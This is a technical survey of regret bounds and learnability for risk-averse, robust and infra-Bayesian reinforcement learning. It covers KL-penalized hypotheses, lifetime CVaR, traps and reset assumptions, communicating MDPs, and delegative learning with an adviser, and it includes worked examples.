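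The table compares the data requirements. In every row, the next states come from P.

| Algorithm | Penalty | Who picks the states and actions | Required coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFZI | KL | whoever collected the dataset | all pairs that any policy can reach under laws near P |
| Q-learning with a simulator | general divergences | the learner, on request | all pairs |
| Q-learning on one run | general divergences | a fixed policy | all pairs, visited regularly |
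| RPQ | general divergences | whoever collected the dataset | as for RFZI, with laws farther from P |
| HyTQ | total variation | the dataset's collector and the learner | pairs that the best robust policy reaches under P |
| ORBIT | total variation, KL, χ² | the learner | no dataset, but C_vr must be finite |

### The reference law as the only unknown

In all of these results, the learner knows the form of the penalty and its parameter in advance and has to learn only P, from data that P generates. Appel and Kosoy describe the same pattern in most work on robust MDPs with balls, where the training data come from the MDP at the centers of the balls. The usual motivation is an agent that trains in a simulator, P, and then works in the physical world, some Q. The guarantee concerns a policy that has stopped learning before any deviation from P occurs.

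An infra-Bayesian agent learns while acting in the real environment. Each candidate P, together with its penalty, is one non-crisp hypothesis, and the true hypothesis allows nature to deviate from its P while the agent is still collecting data, so the data may not identify P. Suppose β = 1 and an arm gives reward 1 in 76.8% of rounds and 0 in the rest. These rewards could arise because P gives a zero with probability 0.232 and nature never deviates, in which case the arm is worth 0.665. They could also arise because P gives a zero with probability 0.1 and nature always plays Q*, in which case the arm is worth 0.841. The agent cannot use the penalty to distinguish the two cases, because the penalty is a term in its score and never appears among the rewards. A learner that assumes its data come from P values the arm at 0.665 in both cases.

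Data from P also contain no information about β, because every hypothesis with the same P allows nature to leave P unchanged, so the learner's designer has to choose β. Lanzani studies an agent that adjusts this parameter in response to evidence. The agent has a prior over several simple models, scores each action by the average of its penalized values under them, and becomes more cautious when even the best model fits past outcomes poorly. Lanzani considers a likelihood-ratio rule for this adjustment, which guarantees the worst-case payoff in the long run even if every model is wrong. If one of the models is right, caution does not lower the agent's payoff in the long run.

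An agent that tolerates too much error in its models ends up maximizing the ordinary mean under the model closest to the truth. One that tolerates too little ends up maximizing the worst-case mean over all distributions that exclude the same outcomes as the true one. With the likelihood-ratio rule, the agent's caution can settle between these extremes or keep changing. For example, a central bank may find that its model predicts the effects of a cautious policy well, switch to a more aggressive policy whose effects the model predicts badly, and then return to the cautious one. In Lanzani's model, each action has a fixed outcome distribution, which can differ from all of the agent's reference models but does not change in response to the agent's earlier actions.

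## Regret against penalized hypotheses when nature may deviate

The regret bounds for KL-penalized models assume that the data come from the reference law. The infra-Bayesian bounds let nature deviate during learning, but only within credal sets. Neither covers a hypothesis that lets nature deviate during learning and penalizes it for doing so. Aryal and colleagues list learnability and regret-style guarantees among the subjects of existing infra-Bayesian theory, but no published result seems to settle this case, which Kosoy left open in 2024. The derivations in this section are therefore our own. They cover hypotheses whose penalties are constants, but not those with weights other than 1.

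Whether penalized hypotheses can be learned depends on how the penalty grows with the learner's lifetime. If nature's deviations incur a penalty at a fixed rate in every round and the score is the total reward, even two hypotheses about two arms can be impossible to learn.

### One penalty for a whole life

Let a hypothesis M give every arm a reference law P_a. In round t the learner pulls arm a_t, nature picks a law Q_t for the reward, and the score rises by the reward plus KL(Q_t‖P_{a_t})/β. The value of a policy π over T rounds is

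V_M(π, T) = min over nature of E[ Σ r_t + (1/β)·Σ KL(Q_t‖P_{a_t}) ].

Let P^π be the distribution of whole sequences of arms and rewards if nature never deviates, and Q the distribution if it uses Q_1, …, Q_T. A deterministic learner pulls the same arm after the same past in both cases, so its choices cancel in the ratio of Q to P^π. What remains is a product with one factor per reward. Taking the logarithm and averaging under Q gives the chain rule:

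E_Q[ Σ KL(Q_t‖P_{a_t}) ] = KL(Q‖P^π).

As in a single episode, nature's payments thus add up to one KL penalty on the whole sequence. The dual formula for entropic risk, which *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) gives for losses, then yields

V_M(π, T) = −(1/β)·ln E_{P^π}[exp(−β(r₁ + … + r_T))].

This is the entropic risk of the learner's total reward under the reference law. (If the learner randomizes, the value is at least this high, because nature cannot bias the learner's coin.)

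The best policy under M always pulls the arm with the highest entropic value v*. Whatever has happened so far, another round multiplies the expected exponential by at least the smallest E[exp(−βr)] of any arm. The infra-Bayesian regret is therefore

Reg_M(π, T) = T·v* − V_M(π, T),

which is the regret from episodic reinforcement learning with entropic risk, for one episode that lasts a lifetime. The bounds for that problem contain a factor of e^{βH/2} or more, so they are useless when H is the whole lifetime.

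In a two-round example, the reference laws give reward 1 with probability 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, and reward 0 otherwise. The learner pulls arm 1 first and switches to arm 2 only after a 0. With β = 1, the expected exponential of minus the total reward is 0.5·e⁻¹·0.684 + 0.5·0.747 = 0.499, so the policy is worth 0.694. Always pulling arm 1 is worth 0.760. The regret is 0.065, compared with an average loss of 0.05 under the reference laws. Nature raises the chance of a first 0 from 50% to 75%, partly because a first 0 leads the learner to the worse arm.

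The exact identity is special to KL. *Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (2015) constructs a divergence from every risk functional that depends only on the distribution of the reward, and entropic risk gives KL. According to *A non-exponential extension of Sanov's theorem via convex duality* (2016), KL is essentially the only one of these divergences that satisfies the chain rule with equality. With other penalties, the amounts from single rounds still add up, but their sum is not the same kind of penalty on the whole lifetime.

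### Two hypotheses about two arms

Let β = 1, and let every reward be 0 or 1. Under hypothesis M, arm 1's reference law gives a 1 with probability 0.5, and arm 2's gives a 1 with probability 0.4. Hypothesis M′ swaps the two laws. Under each hypothesis, the better arm has an entropic value of −ln(0.5·e⁻¹ + 0.5) ≈ 0.380, so the comparator guarantees a score of about 0.380 per round.

Now let nature give a 1 with probability 0.231 on both arms in every round. The table shows what each pull adds to the score.

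| Arm pulled | Expected reward | Penalty under M | Penalty under M′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 0.231 | 0.064 | 0.153 |

The penalties are KL divergences. For example, the one for arm 1 under M is 0.231·ln(0.231/0.5) + 0.769·ln(0.769/0.5) ≈ 0.153.

The learner sees the same data whether M or M′ is the hypothesis in question, so it makes the same pulls in both cases. Whichever arm it pulls, the scores under M and M′ add up to 2·0.231 + 0.153 + 0.064 ≈ 0.679 per round. The two comparators together guarantee 2·0.380 ≈ 0.760. This particular nature may not be the worst one for the learner, so the true regrets can only be larger:

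Reg_M(π, T) + Reg_{M′}(π, T) ≥ 0.081·T.

For every T and every learner, including learners that randomize, at least one of the two regrets is therefore 0.0405·T or more, so the pair is not learnable. The probability 0.231 minimizes the sum of the two scores. Against this nature, a learner that pulls both arms equally often falls short by 0.0405 per round under each hypothesis.

Learnability usually fails because of a trap, as in the example in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. With M and M′, however, the learner can change arms at any time and no pull has lasting effects.

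### What the learner fails to guarantee

In this example both arms pay the same, so no other choice of arms would have earned more. What the learner loses is a guarantee. Low regret under M would mean that, whatever nature does,

expected total reward ≥ 0.380·T − (nature's expected payments) − (an amount negligible relative to T).

If the learner pulls only arm 2, nature incurs a penalty of 0.064 per round under M, so the learner should earn at least 0.316 per round, but it earns 0.231. Pulling only arm 1 satisfies this guarantee under M but violates the corresponding guarantee under M′.

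A guarantee of this form resembles an approach to wrong models that Appel and Kosoy review, in which the regret bound includes a term that grows linearly with the distance between the real environment and the learner's models. A penalized hypothesis fixes the rate in advance, at 1/β units of reward per unit of KL, and counts only deviations on arms that the learner pulls. Our example rules out a guarantee at this exact rate for M and M′ together, but a learner might still achieve a weaker one with a larger allowance for each deviation.

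Nature is penalized only for its deviation on the pulled arm. If it were also penalized for its deviation on the other arm, standard algorithms for adversarial bandits would achieve the promised score. They earn almost as much as the best single arm would have earned, and under M, arm 1's expected reward plus nature's penalty for arm 1 is at least 0.380 in every round. Learnability would still be in doubt, because the comparator would improve too. An even random mix of the arms would then guarantee a score of 0.390.

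### Why credal sets escape the problem

Under one crisp hypothesis, arm 1 has a mean reward of at least 0.380 and arm 2 has a mean of at least 0.291. A second hypothesis swaps these bounds. The values are the same as before, but a nature that gives both arms a mean of 0.231 now violates both hypotheses, so the regret guarantee does not apply. If nature respects one of the hypotheses, the better arm under that hypothesis has a long-run average reward of at least 0.380, and the learner can find it by trying both arms.

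A finite KL penalty excludes no sequence of zeros and ones, so both M and M′ remain in force in every environment. Data can at most make nature's penalty large under one of them. The learner has to meet the regret guarantees for both hypotheses at once, even though they favor different arms. Two crisp hypotheses can also be true together, but then the arm each one favors actually yields at least its guaranteed value.

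### Smaller penalties and other penalties

The argument works for any two probabilities p > p′ in place of 0.5 and 0.4. Choosing nature's probability to minimize the sum of the scores gives a larger regret of at least

(T/β)·ln{ [√(p·p′)·e^{−β} + √((1 − p)(1 − p′))] / [p·e^{−β} + 1 − p] }.

| β | p and p′ | Larger regret per round, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.0405 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.4 | no bound |
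| 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.45 | 0.0125 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 and 0.495 | 0.00125 |

When β is small, deviations incur a large penalty, and nature does not benefit from hiding the difference between 0.5 and 0.4. It can still benefit from hiding a smaller difference, because the learner's loss from choosing the wrong arm is proportional to the gap between the arms, whereas the penalty for hiding the gap is proportional to its square. So for every β > 0 there is a pair of hypotheses that no learner can learn. Near p = 0.5 and for small β, the bound is largest when the gap is about β/2, where it is about β/8 per round.

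The same problem arises with the monotone version of mean-variance with θ = 1, which penalizes nature by E_P[(q − 1)²]/4, where q is the density of nature's law relative to the reference law. With the same two hypotheses, the arms are worth 0.25 and 0.167, and nature's best response to either arm is to make every reward zero. The learner then sees only zeros under both M and M′. Every pull is of the worse arm under one of the hypotheses and adds 0.083 to the regret under that hypothesis, so the two regrets again add up to at least 0.083·T.

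### Scoring the average reward

For a crisp hypothesis, it makes no difference whether one divides the total reward by T before or after taking the worst case. With penalties it does. The general infra-Bayesian definition of learnability uses a utility between 0 and 1 for a whole lifetime, such as normalized discounted reward, and keeps the hypothesis fixed as the future gains weight. The corresponding score for T rounds is

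min over Q of { E_Q[average reward] + KL(Q‖P^π)/β },

which is the entropic risk of the average reward. It equals 1/T times the entropic risk of the total with the parameter β/T in place of β. The penalty for a given deviation stays the same, but the reward at stake in each round shrinks.

Nature can lower the average reward by at most 1, so it never chooses a deviation with a total KL of more than β. Spread over T rounds, such a deviation lowers the average reward very little. A single arm with mean μ has a value of at least μ − β/(8T).

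An ordinary learner with low regret also does well by this score. Let μ* be the highest mean of any arm under the reference laws, and let D be μ* minus the learner's average reward. The proof has three steps:

1. The score is at least μ* − (1/β)·ln E[exp(βD)], where the expectation is under the reference law. Since D is at most 1, exp(βD) is at most 1 + (e^β − 1)·max(D, 0).
2. Because ln(1 + x) ≤ x, the score is at least μ* − ((e^β − 1)/β)·E[max(D, 0)].
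3. E[max(D, 0)] is E[D], the learner's ordinary regret per round, plus the expected amount by which its average reward exceeds μ*. That excess comes only from luck and is at most 1/(4√T) on average.

No policy scores above μ*, because entropic risk never exceeds the mean. The regret for the average reward is therefore at most

((e^β − 1)/β)·(ordinary regret per round + 1/(4√T)).

For β = 1, the factor is 1.72. Therefore, every learner whose ordinary regret per round vanishes learns every class of these hypotheses, including M and M′.

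The parameter can also take a value β_T between a fixed rate and β/T. If the score is the total reward, regret is sublinear whenever β_T tends to zero, however slowly. Nature then has no reason to use a total KL above β_T·T. The learner can pull each arm n times, with n much larger than β_T·T and much smaller than T, and commit to the arm with the highest average. By Pinsker's inequality, which bounds a change in a mean by √(KL/2), nature can shift an arm's average over these n pulls by at most √(β_T·T/(2n)) in expectation, which tends to zero. Exploration uses a negligible share of the rounds, and after the commitment nature can again lower the average only by a vanishing amount.

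Other penalties lead to a credal set. Let c(Q) be nature's payment for using law Q in one round. If the score is the average reward, a single arm is worth

min over Q of { E_Q[r] + T·c(Q) }.

If the score is the average reward and penalties are summed over rounds, only the laws Q with c(Q) = 0 matter as T grows, because any positive penalty eventually outweighs the reduction in average reward. For example, suppose nature can choose any probability of a 1 between 0.4 and 0.6 without penalty, and the penalty in each round is half the amount by which the probability falls below 0.4. If the score is the total reward, nature always chooses 0, and the arm is worth 0.2 per round, including the penalty. If the score is the average reward, the arm is worth 0.4 for every T of 2 or more.

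Crisp learnability then holds again, at least for finitely many arms and outcomes. Nature's total penalty is at most 1, and each deviation of a given size outside the credal set incurs at least some fixed positive penalty, so the expected number of such deviations is bounded. A learner that keeps trying every arm pulls the best one more and more often, so these deviations have less and less effect on that arm's average.

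### CVaR of the lifetime total

Applying CVaR once to the total reward of a lifetime gives nature a fixed budget of another kind. It may make any sequence of arms and rewards at most 1/α times as likely as under the reference law, so the KL divergence over the whole lifetime is at most ln(1/α). By the chain rule and Pinsker's inequality, nature can lower an arm's average reward by at most

√(ln(1/α)/(2T)).

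For α = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.011. The table compares four ways to score an arm that pays 1 with probability 0.5 over 10,000 rounds.

| Score | Limit on nature's total KL | Value per round |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic risk of the total, β = 1 | 10,000 | 0.380 |
| Entropic risk of the average, β = 1 | 1 | 0.49999 |
| CVaR of the total, α = 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.491 |
| CVaR of each draw, α = 0.1 | 23,026 | 0 |

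The limit in the first row depends on how large a penalty nature would accept, and the limit in the last row depends on what the credal sets allow. Only the first row describes an unlearnable class. The last row has the largest limit, but there nature must stay within a credal set in every round.

With lifetime CVaR, nature can still use its budget to mislead the learner early. Suppose a learner pulls two arms, with means of 0.5 and 0.4, a hundred times each and then commits to the one with the higher average. Under the reference laws, it picks the wrong arm about 8% of the time. At α = 0.1, nature can raise this to about 77%. With 1,000 pulls of each arm, the chance of a mistake is about 3 in a million, so a tenfold increase would still leave it negligible.

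The regret per round under lifetime CVaR is at most 1/α times the sum of the ordinary regret per round and 1/(4√T). The proof is the same as for the average reward, except that nature can make a shortfall at most 1/α times as likely. A learner that only maximizes its mean reward therefore has vanishing regret per round. Lifetime CVaR also hardly restrains a long-lived learner from taking small independent risks. Someone who wants caution in every round has to apply CVaR more often.

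### A concern that follows the evidence

The agent in the model of Lanzani becomes more cautious when its models fit the past poorly. After t rounds, the likelihood-ratio rule sets its parameter β to

β_t = LLR_t / (c·t),

where c > 0 is a constant and LLR_t is the logarithm of how much more likely the data are under the best of a wide set of alternative distributions than under the agent's best model. If one of its models is right, LLR_t/t tends to zero and the agent becomes nearly risk-neutral.

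In our two-armed example, suppose the agent's models are M and M′, with equal weight, each treated as a pair of fixed reward probabilities. Both models are wrong, because each arm actually pays 1 with probability 0.231. The agent pulls arm 1 if it considers M more likely and arm 2 if it considers M′ more likely. Low rewards from arm 1 are evidence for M′, under which arm 1 is worse, and low rewards from arm 2 are evidence for M. The agent therefore keeps switching and pulls each arm about half the time. The KL divergence between the true reward distribution and its best model averages 0.108 per round, so β_t settles near 0.108/c.

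With a suitable c, Lanzani's rule guarantees nearly the worst-case payoff when every model is wrong, and almost no loss from caution when some model is close enough to the truth. In our example, the worst-case payoff is 0, and the agent earns 0.231. If M is exactly right, the agent earns about 0.5 per round in the long run, because pulling either arm helps it distinguish M from M′.

This does not conflict with the impossibility result, because penalized regret also requires a specific payoff at every distance from the reference law. A nature that gives both arms a probability of 0.231 is too far from both models for Lanzani's second guarantee to apply.

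## Irreversible mistakes and the reset assumption

In the bandits with penalized hypotheses, the learner could switch arms at any time and still had linear regret. When actions have irreversible consequences, even a learner whose only objective is average reward can have linear regret.

### Heaven and hell

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* takes its example of a trap from a book by Marcus Hutter. In the environment HeavenHell, an agent that first goes left enters heaven and gets a reward of 1 in every later round, while an agent that first goes right enters hell and always gets 0. A second environment swaps the two actions. The learner cannot tell the environments apart before its first action, and its later choices make no difference.

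Let p be the probability that the learner first goes left. Its expected regret over T rounds is (1 − p)T in HeavenHell and pT in the swapped environment. These add up to T, so the larger is at least T/2, and tossing a fair coin achieves this minimum. If the score is the CVaR of the total reward, the coin toss makes the regret worse. At α = 0.2, for example, the worst fifth of outcomes consists entirely of runs spent in hell. The table shows the regret over 1,000 rounds.

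| Score of the total reward | Always left, in HeavenHell | Always left, in the swapped environment | Coin toss, in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 999.3 |

At any α up to 1/2, every learner has a CVaR regret of T in one of the two environments.

In infra-Bayesian terms, each environment is a hypothesis that leaves nature no choice, so the regret is the same as for the mean. A learner could instead adopt a single hypothesis that allows both environments. If nature has to commit before the coin toss, the toss guarantees 500 in expectation and has no regret. If nature can wait until the learner has moved, no policy guarantees anything, so every policy has zero regret. The learner is as likely to end up in hell as before, and regret falls only because the comparator is no longer chosen with knowledge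 of how to reach heaven.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls traps a big open question for both theories, since the real world is full of them, "most notably death".

### What a reset does

Now suppose the process returns to its starting point every ten rounds. The learner goes left in the first episode and, if it ends up in hell, goes right from the second episode on. Its regret is at most 10, however many episodes follow. The post *crisp supra decision processes*, on MDPs with credal sets, includes this guaranteed return in its definition of an episodic process, and all the episodic regret bounds so far depend on it.

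The bounds therefore allow many disasters. If an episode's total reward is between 0 and 1, a regret of 1,000 over a million episodes is compatible with 1,000 ruined episodes. Some algorithms need disasters in order to learn, such as the worst-path learner, which learns that an action can end badly only after it has done so.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a second version of episodic regret that doesn't require a reset. This version divides one long life into blocks and compares the learner in each block with the best policy that starts from the learner's state at the start of that block. If we divide 1,000 rounds into blocks of ten, a learner that goes to hell in the first round has a regret of 10 in the first block and none in the other 99, although it has lost 1,000 in total. Kosoy adds that, for sufficiently general classes of environments, algorithms with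 sublinear regret of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter because they explore at random.

A reset restores the world, but the learner must keep its memory. A chess program gets a reset with every new game, and a robot in a simulator gets one whenever somebody restarts the simulation. For a hospital, each new patient is a reset, but this does not help a patient who died, and the death counts in the regret bound as one bad episode among many. Kosoy gives surgery, rescue work and controlling a spaceship as examples of tasks where this is unacceptable if a simulation cannot capture all the relevant details.

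An agent with one life has a single episode that lasts its whole life, so M = 1. A regret bound of order H√(SAM) is then at least H, which is the most the agent could lose.

### Finding the way back

Other regret bounds do without resets by assuming that the learner can always recover. They measure regret in a single run as

R_T = T·g* − (r₁ + … + r_T),

where g*, the optimal gain, is the highest long-run average reward of any policy. An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second with probability 1. Its diameter D is the average number of steps this takes for the worst pair of states, if the learner uses the fastest policy.

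The standard algorithm is UCRL2, which Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer published in 2010. It keeps confidence sets for all rewards and transition probabilities and finds the MDP within them with the highest gain. It follows the best policy for that MDP until it has doubled the number of visits to some state–action pair, then recomputes. With S states, A actions and diameter D, its regret after T steps is at most of order DS√(AT), up to logarithms, and no algorithm can guarantee less than order √(DSAT). The bounds depend on the diameter because a learner that enters a bad part of the MDP may need about D steps to leave it.

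To see the effect of D, suppose a door connects heaven and hell and opens with probability q each time the learner tries it. After the first move, the process has two states and a diameter of 1/q. The third column shows how many of the first 1,000 rounds a learner spends in hell on average if its first move is wrong and it keeps trying the door. The last column shows how large T must be for the UCRL2 bound, without constants or logarithms, to fall below T with two states and two actions.

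| Chance that the door opens | Diameter | Rounds in hell | Bound is informative after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 800 rounds |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 80,000 rounds |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 632 | 8 million rounds |
| 0 | infinite | 1,000 | never |

A mistake that takes most of the learner's life to recover from is almost as bad as an irreversible one. Learnability requires the diameter to stay fixed as the horizon grows. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with a stove that burns the agent for half its expected life and then starts turning things to gold. The agent can test this hypothesis only by spending half its life touching hot stoves. If the stove changed after some fixed number of burns, a sufficiently long-lived agent could test the hypothesis in a small fraction of its life.

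The diameter can also be infinite because the state space includes states that no policy can reach, which is harmless. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric note that designers often include such states, for example impossible combinations of speed and position for a car on a hill. Their algorithm, TUCRL, doesn't need to know in advance which states these are, and its regret bound depends only on the diameter of the communicating part. TUCRL doesn't help with heaven and hell, which the learner can easily reach but not leave.

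A stronger assumption is ergodicity, which means roughly that every policy keeps visiting every state, so the learner sees them all whether or not it explores. According to *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025), part of the earlier work on the lowest possible regret in a fixed MDP relies on such an assumption, while the corresponding question for bandits is mostly solved.

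### When nature can hold the door shut

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* credits Kosoy with a theorem for infra-Bayesian learners that extends the result on finitely many arms. Under this theorem, any class of crisp infra-POMDPs with finitely many states is learnable if every infra-POMDP in the class is communicating. In an infra-POMDP, the agent sees observations instead of the state, and nature picks the distribution of each next state from a credal set. Communicating means that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whichever distributions nature picks from the credal sets.

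The last condition is stronger than it may seem. If the probability that the door opens can be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5, the agent escapes from hell after at most 100 tries on average. If it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, nature can choose 0 and keep the door shut forever. The second hypothesis is therefore not communicating, even though every fixed probability in its interval except 0 gives a communicating MDP.

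An agent can create this problem itself by simplifying its model. *crisp supra decision processes* describes how to merge several states of an MDP into one and let nature decide which of them the agent is in. The agent's guarantees under the merged model also hold in the original MDP. But suppose three rooms lie in a row, and going right always leads to the next room. If we merge the first two rooms, going right from the merged room leads either to the third room or back to the merged room, and nature can choose the second outcome every time. Nature can then keep the agent out of the third room, which it could always reach within two steps in the original MDP, so the theorem no longer applies.

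The same post models a population of Sumatran tigers that is either extant or extinct. If a conservation group fights poaching, the probability of extinction is 0.06 per year. If it does nothing, the probability is between 0.08 and 0.2, depending on how well connected the subpopulations are. Extinction is permanent, so the model is not communicating. If a year with tigers is worth 1, fighting poaching yields 16.7 on average, and doing nothing yields an average of only 5 in the worst case.

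Yet this trap does not prevent learnability. The population dies out under either policy, so even a group that always does nothing has a regret of at most 11.7 over any number of years, or about 0.012 per year over a millennium. When the best policy also ends in the trap, regret per round tends to zero for every learner, so it does not measure how well the learner did before entering the trap.

### Risk aversion and slow exits

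If a wrong first move leaves a learner behind a door that opens one time in ten, the setback is minor for a learner that maximizes the mean, but not for every risk-averse learner. The table shows how much the wrong move reduces the total value of 1,000 rounds if the learner keeps trying the door.

| Score | Loss |
|---|---|
| Mean of the total | 10 |
| CVaR of the total, α = 0.2 | 25 |
| Entropic risk of the total, β = 0.1 | 30 |
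| Entropic risk of the total, β = 1 | 895 |
| Nested CVaR, α = 0.2 | 1,000 |

Under the nested CVaR, nature can keep the door shut forever. The hypothesis built from this CVaR is communicating only if the door opens with probability above 0.8.

Under entropic risk, keeping the door shut for one round adds a penalty of −ln(0.9)/β to the score that nature minimizes, and prevents the learner from earning 1. For β = 1 the penalty is 0.105, so nature keeps the door shut for nearly the whole life. In general, nature does this if the door opens with a probability below 1 − e^{−β}, which is 0.63 for β = 1. For β = 0.1 the threshold is 0.095, just below the door's probability of 0.1, so the loss remains bounded.

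With β = 1, the pair of environments is therefore unlearnable even with the door. Every learner makes the wrong first move with probability at least 1/2 in one of them, where its regret is at least 894 over 1,000 rounds and grows linearly with T. If the score is instead the entropic risk of the average reward, nature's budget at β = 1 is only enough to keep the door shut for about nine rounds, so the loss is again negligible over a long life.

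Average-reward control under entropic risk studies the limit of the lifetime value divided by T. As the example shows, this limit can depend on the starting state even if the learner can always get from hell to heaven. Howard and Matheson ruled this out in 1972 by assuming that every policy eventually leads from every state to every other. If bad states are unavoidable, nature can steer the learner into them from any starting state and hold it there, so the long-run value is the same for every starting state, though perhaps low.

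Later work by Giovanni Di Masi and Łukasz Stettner treats the case of small β and also uses a minorization condition. Under such a condition, there is a fixed probability that the next state is drawn from one common distribution, whatever the current state and action. In effect, the process is occasionally reset at random.

These conditions make the control problem well-behaved, but a regret bound must also account for learning. The entropic-risk regret bounds of Fei and colleagues and of Liang and Luo apply to episodic problems.

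### States that training never visits

In online robust reinforcement learning, the learner trains in an environment P and is judged by its worst-case value over a set of laws around P. It can restart the training environment any number of times, but the worst case may still contain something like a trap. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an MDP that has a good state with reward 1 per step and a bad state with reward 0.

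An episode has three steps and starts in the good state. In training, the process never leaves the good state. In the bad state, one of two actions leads back to the good state with probability p and the other with a lower probability q, but the learner doesn't know which is which. Nature may move a probability of up to ρ from one next state to another, including next states that are impossible under P. (This is a ball in total variation distance.)

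Take ρ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.4. In the worst case, the process moves to the bad state with probability 0.1 after the first step. The best policy then has a robust value of 2.79, and a policy that takes the wrong action in the bad state has a value of 2.74. Since the learner never sees the bad state, it can only guess which action is right there. In one of the two possible versions of the MDP, its regret is at least 0.025 per episode, or 250 over 10,000 episodes. For longer episodes, Lu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order ρHK over K episodes.

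A learner that can request sample transitions from any state avoids this difficulty because it can sample the bad state directly. For a learner without that access, a small chance of reaching the bad state in training hardly helps. If the good state leads to it with probability 2^{−H}, the learner needs a number of episodes exponential in H to learn about it.

Infra-Bayesian regret is not linear in this example, because nature acts in the same environment where the learner learns. If nature sends the process to the bad state, the learner can try both actions there, as in a two-armed bandit. If nature never does, the learner earns 3 per episode, more than the 2.79 that the best policy guarantees.

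Lu and colleagues avoid the hardness result by assuming that the lowest robust value of any state is zero. This holds, for example, if there are fail states that give no reward and that the process never leaves. The worst transition nature can choose then leads to a state with value zero, where the learner has nothing to learn because no action helps. In the hard example, the learner needed to know how to recover, but under this assumption the worst outcome is irreversible.

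It also turns the problem into one about CVaR. For a nonnegative value function V whose minimum is 0,

min over the ball of E_Q[V] = (1 − ρ)·CVaR_{1−ρ}(V),

where the CVaR is taken under P. If the next state is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, and ρ = 0.2, nature moves a probability of 0.2 to the zero, which leaves 0.7. The CVaR at level 0.8 is 0.875, and 0.8 · 0.875 is also 0.7. The credal set of CVaR contains only next states that can occur in training, and the factor 1 − ρ acts like a discount.

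Under this assumption, the algorithm OPROVI-TV achieves a regret of order √K. It estimates the transition probabilities and plans for the worst case with an exploration bonus. To find a policy within ε of the best, it needs about

min{H, 1/ρ} · H²SA/ε²

episodes, up to logarithms. With H = 20, it needs ten times fewer episodes for ρ = 0.5 than for the ordinary mean. A larger ρ helps because nature can send the process to the worst state with probability ρ at every step, so the advantage of being in a good state lasts only about 1/ρ steps.

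Lu and colleagues apply the result to a warehouse that must decide how much to order when demand may shift. In their model, the fail state is an emergency that the warehouse can never leave. They also point out an essential error in the proof of a 2022 paper by Dong and co-authors, which claimed √K regret when every state can follow every other in training.

Later work has replaced the fail-state assumption with a condition on how far nature can take the agent beyond the training data. For example, ORBIT's regret bounds depend on the visit ratio C_vr, which is infinite in Lu and colleagues' example because training never visits the bad state.

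### Priors, constraints and advisers

If no learner can have low regret in every environment of a class, one can instead ask for low average regret under a prior. Suppose a learner assigns probability 0.6 to HeavenHell and 0.4 to the swapped environment. The Bayes-optimal policy goes left, and its Bayesian regret is 0.4T. The prior determines which policy is optimal, but the regret is still linear. For a countable class and a prior that gives every member positive probability, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows that Bayesian regret can vanish only if the class is learnable in the ordinary sense.

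A prior that favors the true environment reduces the loss. With probability 0.999 on HeavenHell, the Bayesian regret is 0.001T, but whether this is reassuring depends on where the 0.999 came from. A risk-averse Bayesian may also choose differently from a risk-neutral one. If a third action pays 0.3 forever in both environments and the prior is 0.6 to 0.4, going left has the higher mean, but its CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0, so the risk-averse learner chooses the third action.

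Sublinear Bayesian bounds without resets thus need a further assumption. *Dimensional regret without resets* gives a bound in terms of the bias span, the largest difference that the starting state can make to the best policy's total reward. A finite bias span rules out traps, since the reward lost by entering a trap grows with the agent's lifetime.

Constraints are another way to express caution. In a constrained MDP, the learner minimizes one long-run average cost while keeping others below given limits. *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy, 2024) uses posterior sampling, the counterpart of Thompson sampling for MDPs, and obtains a Bayesian regret of order DS√(AT) for each cost. With 10 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, this permits an average violation of 0.2 per round over a million rounds and 0.02 over 100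 million. The limits hold in the long run, but not while the learner is finding out what violates them. The bound also assumes a communicating MDP, so the learner can recover from any violation. A learner that must respect its limits from the first round needs an action it already knows to be safe, which it lacks in HeavenHell.

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning gets the missing knowledge from an adviser. In any round, the learner can delegate, in which case the adviser picks the action and the learner observes both the action and its result. The adviser has to satisfy two conditions in every state:

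- It never takes an action that lowers the best attainable long-run average reward.
- It takes an optimal action with probability greater than some ε.

The second condition is weak. An adviser who picks arms at random satisfies it in a bandit, where every arm is safe, so a learner that always delegates to this adviser can still have linear regret.

Each of the learner's N hypotheses describes both the environment and the adviser. The learner draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then draws again. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If not, the action could be a trap, so the learner delegates to the adviser.

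Suppose the learner draws HeavenHell from the two environments and plans to go left. The adviser would never go left in the swapped environment, so the learner delegates. If the adviser then goes left, the learner knows after one delegation that it is in HeavenHell, and it has no regret.

In general, if future rewards count for about L rounds, Kosoy's bounds grow like L^{3/4} for the regret and L^{1/4} for the number of delegations. For L equal to 100 million, these are a million and 100, leaving out all other factors. Those factors can be large, because the regret bound is informative only if L exceeds

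N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1),

apart from a constant, where t measures how costly a mistake can be when it is not fatal. With 10 hypotheses, 4 actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 9, this is about 320 million rounds.

The theorem covers finitely many ordinary MDPs, so nature has no choices. The learner must know L in advance. The main assumption is that the adviser already knows which actions are traps in every state the learner might reach.
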